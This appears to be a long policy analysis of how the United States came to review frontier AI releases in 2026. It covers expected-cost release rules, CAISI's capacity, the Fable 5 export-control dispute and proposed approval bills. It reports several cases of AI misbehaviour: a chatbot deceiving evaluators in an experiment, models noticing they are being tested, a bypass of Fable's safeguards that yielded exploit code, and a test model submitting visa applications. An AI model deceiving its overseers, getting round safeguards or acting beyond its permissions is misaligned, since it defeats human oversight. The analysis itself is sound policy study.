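The basic rule is to release a model if p × H < C, where p is the probability of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of withholding the model. The probability should take account of the test results and any conditions on release. The harm should include only what the release would add, which may be little if criminals can already download a similar model. The cost includes the developer's lost sales and the benefits that users lose, such as repairs to software flaws.

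A test result changes the probability that a model is dangerous but does not settle whether it is. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the authority blocks every flagged model, it would block 4 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones, and approve 1 dangerous model.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
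|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

About 70% of the blocked models are safe, even though the test correctly clears nine in ten safe models. This is because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, more than nine in ten of the blocked models would be safe.

Blocking flagged models can still be sensible, even though most of them are probably safe. Suppose that each dangerous model would cause $5 billion of harm if released, and that withholding any model costs $100 million. The authority should then withhold a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 2%. That probability is 5% before testing, about 30% after a flag and about 1.2% after a pass, so the authority should follow the test. For 100 models, the expected cost of doing so is $6.35 billion, made up of $5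 billion from the one dangerous model that passes and $1.35 billion from the 13.5 models that are blocked. Releasing all 100 would cost $25 billion, and withholding them all would cost $10 billion.

If a dangerous model would instead cause $20 billion of harm, the limit falls to 0.5%, and passing the test no longer justifies release. For that, the test would have to catch about 92% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms.

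Using the same figures, suppose that every blocked developer appeals and the authority runs a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it blocks only the models that fail both tests, the number of safe models blocked falls from 9.5 to about 1. But the number of dangerous models released rises from 1 to 1.8, and at $5 billion of harm each, the total expected cost rises to about $9.4 billion. The authority should therefore weigh both results together on appeal, rather than clear a model just because it passed the second test.

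All of these numbers are assumptions, and the proportion of dangerous models is especially uncertain. The FDA can estimate many risks from a century of experience with medicines, but no comparable record exists for frontier models.

### How many reviewers the work needs

The average number of reviews under way equals the number of releases per day multiplied by the length of a review in days. If reviews take 36 days on average, about 3 are under way at once with 30 releases a year, and about 12 with 120 releases a year. If each review occupied eight testers, the authority would need 24 testers in the first case and nearly 100 in the second. But if developers submitted 10 of the 30 releases in the same week, the authority would need enough testers for 10 reviews or would have to make some applicants wait.

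Salvador expected few reviews at once, because few companies could afford training runs above 10^26 operations. Two years later, many leading models fall below that threshold, and an authority that lowered it or reviewed frequent updates would have many more reviews to do. Suppose it could handle 3 reviews at a time, or about 30 a year, and received 120 applications a year. About 90 models a year would then be released without a finished review if late reviews meant automatic release, or added to a growing queue if developers had to wait.

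CAISI has little money for such work. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a two-year loan, while Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only CAISI's regular $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

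If CAISI spent all $15 million on reviews, it would have $500,000 for each of 30 releases or $125,000 for each of 120. The real amounts would be lower, because CAISI also studies foreign models and develops standards. The British institute's budget would allow almost $3 million for each of 30 releases, though it too has other work. The FAA employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft. An AI authority would have far fewer products to examine, but Salvador found it hard to imagine one checking developers' experiments without considerable expertise of its own.

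More money would help CAISI. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes it will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the hearing FedScoop covered, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the necessary experts could easily earn more at private companies. Khan expects salaries and secure facilities for classified work to limit CAISI more than computing power will, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, as industry fees do at the FDA, where they cover slightly more than half of the budget for medical product safety. But the authority could then come to depend on the companies it reviews.

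CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The agency, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director in November 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that a month earlier, the White House was planning to bring in three of the agency's senior officials. The move might give testers more influence over decisions, but critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that it would also let politics influence the findings.

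### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A test that shows a model doing something dangerous is strong evidence that it has the ability, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have tried the right method. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step, improved the performance of existing models without further training, so tests run before its discovery would have underestimated what users could soon do. Researchers also publish new ways around models' safeguards every month, so a safeguard that works on the day of approval may fail a few weeks later.

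Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In an experiment by Olli Järviniemi and Evan Hubinger, which Salvador cites, a chatbot acting as an assistant at a simulated company deceived evaluators about what it had done. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so testers need scenarios that closely resemble real work. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave badly once customers use it.

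Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of how it will behave. A model that repeatedly fails to exploit a software flaw, despite good tools and expert help, probably cannot do so yet, unless it is hiding its skill. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, testers have to predict what it will do in situations they may not have imagined. They have no agreed method for this, so they cannot say how often they would be wrong.

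Results also depend on who does the testing. Transformer found that the published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. Britain's larger staff may have found more, but developers do not have to list every finding, and CAISI may have reported its own privately. The most direct way to learn how often CAISI's tests are wrong is to compare its assessments with how the models behave after release, but outsiders cannot do this while the assessments remain secret.

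## How the United States came to approve releases in 2026

No US statute sets a burden of proof, rules on deadlines or an appeals process for releasing new AI models. Yet on 29 June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both waiting for officials' consent before offering their newest models to the general public. This happened within four weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any approval requirement.

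### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to selected partners, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Little else changed, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, and that industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

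The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for this early access, under which officials and the developer would choose the "trusted partners" together. The text, as printed in the Federal Register, sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part and no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find. Early access is limited to 30 days, and no decision is due at the end of that period.

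Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all of departments' existing legal powers. An official who already had the power to restrict a model could therefore use it without contradicting the order's wording, and ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted one.

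### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

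The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Export rules normally specify which goods and technologies need a licence for all companies. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

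The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that this risk existed, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. But he gave no supporting facts, and the licence requirement covered the whole world even though the regulation concerns particular countries.

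Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in Business Standard.

The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer that had verified its customers' identities from the start might have been able to keep serving Americans. Export control is an uneven substitute for release approval because it can shut down a mass-market service completely but leave a service for vetted Americans running.

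It is also fast, because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences, did not have to agree to this letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review was required and none had taken place. That speed would be valuable if a released model were helping attackers. But without interagency review, nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check the evidence before an American company lost a product that it says hundreds of millions of people use.

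### The disputed bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of it. They disagree about how much the method unlocked and how Anthropic behaved when officials called.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Administration officials gave a much more serious account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business'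 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Officials also said they had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order, and that the company then dismissed their concerns. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

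Anthropic's technical account is the more convincing of the two because it names models on which outsiders can repeat the test. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the Amazon team had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions. But officials may have had other evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

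Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the department's testing unit. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were good but the model was too dangerous to rely on them. CAISI published no assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was its view.

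The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on what a model adds to an adversary's existing abilities from controls based on whether the model has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could do the same, succeeds under the first test and is irrelevant under the second. The first test is a better guide to the harm a release would add, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do, and if they wait until they are sure, they may act too late to contain the ability. The second test is easier to administer but could cover almost any frontier model.

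### How the controls ended

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter what evidence he had, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restrictions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Commerce Department had published no such criteria, and it restored access in steps negotiated with the company.

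On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

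Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model, and said it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. But the new classifier also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The company promised much more than that repair. For future models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It would also report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is unclear how many of them Lutnick demanded. The dispute began over one bypass and ended with the company promising the government a larger part in testing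 its later releases, which is close in effect to accepting conditions on a licence.

### What is exported when a model answers

The deemed export rule covers the release of controlled "technology" or source code. It fits a foreign engineer who handles a model's weights, because the weights are the technology. It is a much poorer fit for a foreign customer, who sends a question over the internet and receives an answer while the weights, design and source code stay on the developer's computers.

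Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if the technology is not revealed. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or its source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

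The best argument for the Commerce Department is that giving access to a model is a little like handing over the technology if rivals can copy the model's abilities through distillation, the training of an imitation on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that laborious kind of copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers one.

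The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could instead be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop another controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would suit a narrow rule about, say, answers on weapons design, but Lutnick's letter named no such items and restricted the two models as a whole. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear.

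The statute also requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control, and the House members asked whether Lutnick had complied. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the company with much less practical need for a ruling.

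If the department's reading is right, it could require a licence from almost any American company that sells an AI service to foreigners. If the reading is wrong, the government lacks the authority to use its strongest means of stopping an online model, though it would still have a good case for controlling transfers of unpublished weights.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the request of officials, who had seen its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. This sequence comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De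 Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress.

OpenAI described a request and mentioned no order, licence or penalty, and section 3(c) of the executive order stated that the new framework did not require anyone's permission. Conner infers that the company complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as wanting a say in the framework, which officials were still writing. But Kessler's testimony in July supports Conner's inference. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

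By late June nearly every leading American developer had agreed to reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had accepted the terms, and the administration was pressing Meta, the last to hold out, according to a New York Times report cited in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*. Meta said it hoped to sign soon.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly when the order's 60 days ran out. The administration declined to publish it, and it was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's later model Astra, which officials also reviewed, had to meet the same conditions as GPT-5.6, or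 whether a smaller company would get the same treatment.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House added a second arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, audits by an outside firm, and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring said the accord moved in the opposite direction from the June order, since it leaves supervision mainly to the companies.

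On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Its name follows his instruction that the government say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would carry, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

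The charter the group adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but it began work on a system through which developers would report breaches and misbehaving models. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, said the same week that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials remained able to verify the results. He wanted companies to test models before release and pointed to existing liability law as a way to hold them accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

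The accord had no dates until the six companies met the SI Force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

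The December deadline therefore applies only to hiring an auditor. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December and release a new model on 1 January without breaking the pledges. The auditors' findings could still be useful later if officials see them, because reviewers would then have information besides the developer's own account.

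### Whether this is licensing

Review remains formally voluntary. The June order does not, by its own terms, create a permit, the accord and its deadlines are pledges, and no general rule makes it illegal to release a model without approval. Even so, the government's actions in June and July resembled licensing in some ways.

| | Order of 2 June | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
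| Duty to obtain consent | None | For any foreign user | None |
| When officials acted | Before release, if the developer agrees | Three days after release | Before the public launch |
| Penalty for refusing | None stated | Civil and criminal | None stated |
| Published standard for consent | None | None | None |
| Public access withheld | No fixed period | 19 days for Fable 5 | 12 days until clearance |

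*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) made the claim in its title by 29 June, when GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval. Conner later argued at length that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He calls the programme voluntary "in name only", because a company that declines to take part has reason to expect a letter like Anthropic's.

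The administration rejects that account. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials say they issued the letter in response to a specific danger after persuasion had failed, and withdrew it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

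The label fits June and July well, because two leading developers had finished models they wanted to sell and each waited until officials agreed. Kessler's remark about "tools" makes it hard to see the second wait as a free choice. It is less clear that the label describes a lasting system. Both delays were short, neither ended in a refusal, and no developer is known to have launched a model against officials' wishes. The threat is most effective while it is untested. If a developer did launch without agreement, the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to send another letter, and a court might then decide whether answering a question is an export.

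Anthropic's case was also worse for the company than ordinary licensing, which normally lets a licence holder keep selling a product unless something changes. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch but still had to withdraw the model three days afterwards. Its cooperation gave it no enforceable protection, and the order expressly creates no rights against the government.

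Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the hypothetical examples of officials choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" and leaving out the other, or holding back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so suspicion of the June letter was reasonable. OpenAI also had to delay GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against a simple vendetta. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution. Whether Anthropic's conduct justified this difference depends on what happened in the phone calls of 12 June, and the participants' accounts of those calls contradict each other.

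Critics in both parties objected to the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy in private letters to single companies. Hoefer warned that such decisions can add up to a de facto rule before a formal one is written, with no chance for those affected to comment. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

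Few of these critics oppose letting the government stop a dangerous release. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions that courts can review. On the evening it shut its models down, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

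## Bills that would require approval, and the limits courts would set

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of the statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June, but none had become law by 5 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most comprehensive: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

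### What each proposal would do

The table adds two further proposals, a House bill that relies on the National Security Agency and a draft that Anthropic wrote.

| Proposal | Who tests | What stops a release | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The lack of an approval | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | A pending review, or NSA recommendations that the developer has not carried out | In two House committees since November |
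| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A government order | Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of a July bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | A decision by the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court order | Leaked in October, not introduced |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Act would still change developers' legal position considerably, because in June OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 against officials' wishes. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff wants binding rules because he thinks a company that slows down for safety falls behind competitors that do not.

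The American AI Security Act, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler, has the clearest timetable. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department and the NSA to write rules for covered models. Before first releasing such a model, and again after any substantial modification, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider search than the June executive order's hacking benchmark.

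The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish the process in time. Without reaching a decision, officials could therefore delay a model for about two months at most. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the agency because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that he announced the bill on 18 September and said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

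Trahan wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines protection against catastrophe as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles weighing expected harm against what would be lost by withholding a model, and is just as hard to apply. The bill covers companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development. One supporter said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Obernolte that this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

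Trahan's revised version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department bills. Broadband Breakfast reported that the July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, but that the revised version, as Trahan summarized it on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules do. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

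Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed it, which would be September 2028 if he signed it on 1 March 2027. The emergency power would apply almost at once.

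Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, later introduced a bill that would require Energy Department testing of the most powerful models before developers could market them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had worked on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years, and would require federal approval of high-risk systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI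 Companies* (2026). Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill.

The size of the penalty matters for all of these bills. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on emergency shutdowns, would let the Homeland Security Department fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that earned the bill's minimum of $500 million a year would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so at either maximum fine the company would lose money by not complying.

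### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make blocking a model much harder. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that the department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk.

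Imminence is hard to prove for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Criminals might need months to prepare a biological attack with a new model's help, so the department could have good evidence that the model was dangerous and still fail to show that the harm was imminent.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to weigh the harm of not issuing one. The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

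Hashim also thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". After June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's decisions. But a law could require officials to give reasons and face prompt court review without making them prove imminent catastrophe first. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

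On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published what he called an early outline of possible legislation, which would go much further than the leaked draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, the government could block a model deemed unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Amodei also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer used a powerful new model to build its successors.

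The outline therefore includes binding standards, which the leaked draft ruled out, and its requirements begin well before a model's release. But the October draft was weak in its details on proof and deference, and an outline can easily leave such details vague. Anthropic's next statutory text will be better evidence of how much the company's position has changed.

### Supporters, opponents and votes

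Developers, safety groups and politicians disagree about who should test models and whether anyone should be able to block a release. OpenAI's federal proposal would require evaluations but not government approval, with liability for severe harm as a backstop. Khan notes that the proposal states this liability as a single principle, although the other duties would have few consequences without it. NetChoice, an industry group, objects even to audits, arguing that sharing data could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

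Some groups that want regulation would rather create a market of private verifiers than have officials write detailed rules. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of one such group, Fathom, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could keep up. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that if evaluators can certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, they will compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Both could be right if the government licensed verifiers and removed those that missed serious problems. The original FRONTIER proposal included licences for verifiers.

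People who otherwise agree differ on whether federal law should override state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Companies prefer one set of rules to fifty. But if a weak federal law overrode stronger state ones, only Congress could fix it. None of the three Commerce Department bills would now override stronger state laws.

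President Trump opposes anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Other critics think approval is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. AP also quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer. Purser's reason is that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to understand.

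The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

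Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills with Republican sponsors have better prospects, which favours the American AI Security Act and the SAFE AI Act over the MONITOR Act unless Schiff finds a Republican co-sponsor.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

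A developer that challenged a model approval law in court would argue that a model is more like a book than an aircraft. The federal government routinely requires approval for new aircraft, but a law requiring approval before anyone published a book would be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher, examines the lawsuits that restrictions on AI models and research would probably face under the First Amendment's protection of speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it with those challenges in mind.

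The developer would argue on free-speech grounds that requiring approval is a prior restraint, meaning a rule or order that prevents speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The closest precedents on computer code come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the government required export licences for strong encryption programs and treated posting them on the internet as an export.

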